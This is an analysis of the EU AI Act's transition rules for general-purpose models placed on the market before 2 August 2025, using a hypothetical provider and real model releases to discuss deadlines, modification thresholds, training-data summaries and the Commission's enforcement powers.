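The French company used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is a provider. This favours the original developer, because Brennick could have done the same training and kept its extra time. The Commission justifies the one-third test mainly by the size of the change, which would be the same whichever company did the training. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how another company's modification will change the risk, but Aster was not such a model.

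The result can also depend on what the French company knows. If it neither knows nor can estimate Aster's training compute, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP, because Aster did not have systemic risk:

10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is one-sixtieth of the real threshold, so a modest modification could make the company a provider. The company can avoid this by estimating the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, if Brennick has published them.

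If the French company fine-tunes Aster through Brennick's online service, it may never hold the modified parameters. The Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so Brennick might count as having made the change. In that case, the modified model would still be Aster, with a deadline in 2027.

### Real models close to the cut-off

Several well-known models came out within weeks of 2 August 2025. Their release dates are public, but for some of them the deadline depends on training details that the developer has not disclosed.

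| Model | Release | Pre-training run | Likely deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 28 July 2025 | Irrelevant, as the release was before the cut-off | 2 August 2027 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | Its own | 5 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | Not disclosed | 2 August 2027 if it shares a run with Claude Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Not disclosed | 7 August 2025, unless it continues an older model |
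| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21 August 2025 | That of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024 | 2 August 2027 |

Under the lifecycle test, DeepSeek-V3.1 appears to count as the same model as the original V3. It would therefore have until August 2027 to comply, even though it came out 19 days after the cut-off. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and made V3.1 by training it on about 840 billion more, an increase of less than 6 per cent. V3.1 would probably have counted as the same model even under the draft's one-third test.

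Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.1 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two share a pre-training run. The origins of GPT-5 are even less certain, because OpenAI used the name for several models working together. One could be new and another developed from an older model.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under terms that withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but allowed them to use products containing those models. Under the guidelines, Llama 4 would still be a legacy model if any such product reached the EU before 2 August 2025, as one probably did.

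A company that relies on the 2027 deadline should therefore keep proof of when the large pre-training run began and when the model first became available in the EU.

### What falls due in August 2027

By 2 August 2027, Brennick must meet the same duties for Aster that the provider of a new model must meet on release, including the technical documentation and the published training summary. If Aster has systemic risk, Brennick must also meet the extra duties by that date. The open-source exemptions are the same as for new models.

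Developers of old models will find some of this difficult because they did not collect their data with these documents in mind. Clifford Chance explains that the summary template includes a list of the top 10 per cent of crawled internet domains, ranked by the amount of content collected. If Brennick kept the text but deleted the web addresses in 2024, it cannot produce that list.

The Commission does not require providers of legacy models to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, where they cannot undo what they did in the past. The same applies where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. Providers have to disclose and justify each such gap in the copyright policy and the training summary, so Brennick cannot leave the list of domains blank without explanation.

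This is a sensible compromise for the original training, since retraining a large model can cost as much as building a new one. But a newspaper publisher could learn in August 2027 that Brennick no longer knows which websites it copied, and have no right under the AI Act to make Brennick remove the publisher's articles from the model.

The excuse is much weaker for later updates. When Brennick trained Aster further in November 2025, the template had been public for over three months, so Brennick could have recorded the new sources. The guidelines do not define a disproportionate burden, but a company that kept developing a model for two years will struggle to argue that it could not keep a list of its sources. After the deadline, the company must also update the summary if it trains the model on more data. Clifford Chance says these updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change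 is significant.

### What the Commission can demand before then

LexBlog expressed the usual view that the rules become enforceable for existing models in August 2027. That is correct for fines over missing documents. The Commission cannot punish Brennick in December 2026 for failing to publish a summary that is not yet due.

The Commission's other powers are less clearly limited. Article 111(3) postpones providers' obligations but does not mention the Commission's powers, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission could use a request for information under Article 91 to ask Brennick when it first released Aster in the EU and whether the November version came from the same pre-training run. It needs those answers to determine whether the 2027 deadline applies.

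Article 92 may go further, because it lets the AI Office evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if nobody suspects a breach. Article 93 then allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate. On this reading, the Commission could act against a dangerous legacy model before August 2027. A provider could object that answering requests and granting access are also obligations under the Act, so Article 111(3) postpones them too. The wording supports that objection to some extent, but accepting it would leave the Commission unable even to check a company's claim to the extra time.

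The Commission has not publicly tested either reading. It did not name the companies that received its August 2026 requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the questions concerned legacy models.

In the meantime, companies that build on a legacy model must do without the documentation that the Act will later guarantee them. The model's extra time does not extend to their own products. According to the Commission's FAQ, the bans on certain AI practices apply to every system, whatever its age. Since August 2026, a chatbot built on Aster has also had to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

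### Why high-risk systems are different

By contrast, the Act requires most older high-risk systems to comply only if their design changes significantly.

| What is already on the market | Cut-off | When the extra time ends |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027, with or without changes |
| High-risk system for private users | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | When its design changes significantly; otherwise never |
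| High-risk system for public authorities | The same dates | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Part of certain large EU databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Commission's FAQ is unreliable for high-risk systems. It still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, and it puts the deadline for public authorities at 31 December 2030. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, sets that deadline at 2 August 2030.

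The maker of a recruitment tool has a reason to avoid major improvements, because a redesign would bring the tool under the rules for high-risk systems. Brennick, by contrast, has a reason to keep improving Aster instead of training a successor, because its own updates do not change the deadline. A fixed end date protects the public better, because an unchanged high-risk system can stay outside the requirements permanently.

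### Whether the extra time rewards updating old models

A company that trains a new model has to publish a training summary and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk before release. If it puts the same effort into updating a model released before August 2025, it can postpone both until August 2027. The April draft would have limited this advantage by treating a large enough update as a new model. Companies seem to value the extra time, since Maynard thought that most of those without a training summary in the summer of 2026 were relying on it.

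The usual reply is that the problem will disappear because developers will have withdrawn most of these models by August 2027. Leading developers do replace their models quickly, and those that want the best results will eventually need a new pre-training run. Companies are also unlikely to base their strategy on two years of lighter paperwork.

Withdrawal does not always end a provider's obligations. If Brennick retires the June 2025 version of Aster but keeps selling the November version, the model is still on the market under the Commission's definition. If it withdraws every version in July 2027, it will probably never publish a summary, and copyright holders will never learn what data it used. Article 111(3) covers models that "have been placed on the market", with no exception for withdrawn ones, so on a strict reading the summary could still be due. The Commission seems unlikely to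 use its limited staff to pursue that argument.

Copies of models with freely downloadable parameters remain in use after the developer stops working on them. A small research team may have no money left to document a model from 2024, but it could still have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training content.

There is no reliable count of the legacy models still offered in the EU in late 2026. The best indication of the original number dates from the time of the guidelines, when the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That makes at most 327 known models, but some are too narrow to count as general-purpose or never reached the EU, and Epoch AI may have missed others. Probably far fewer are still sold through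 online services, while most of the downloadable ones are likely to remain available.

The Commission could still reduce the incentive by bringing back the one-third test for a provider's own updates, since it can amend its guidelines without changing the law. With eight months left, this would do little for the training summaries. It would matter more for an old model that passes 10^25 FLOP through further training, because its provider would have to assess the risks on release instead of waiting until August 2027.
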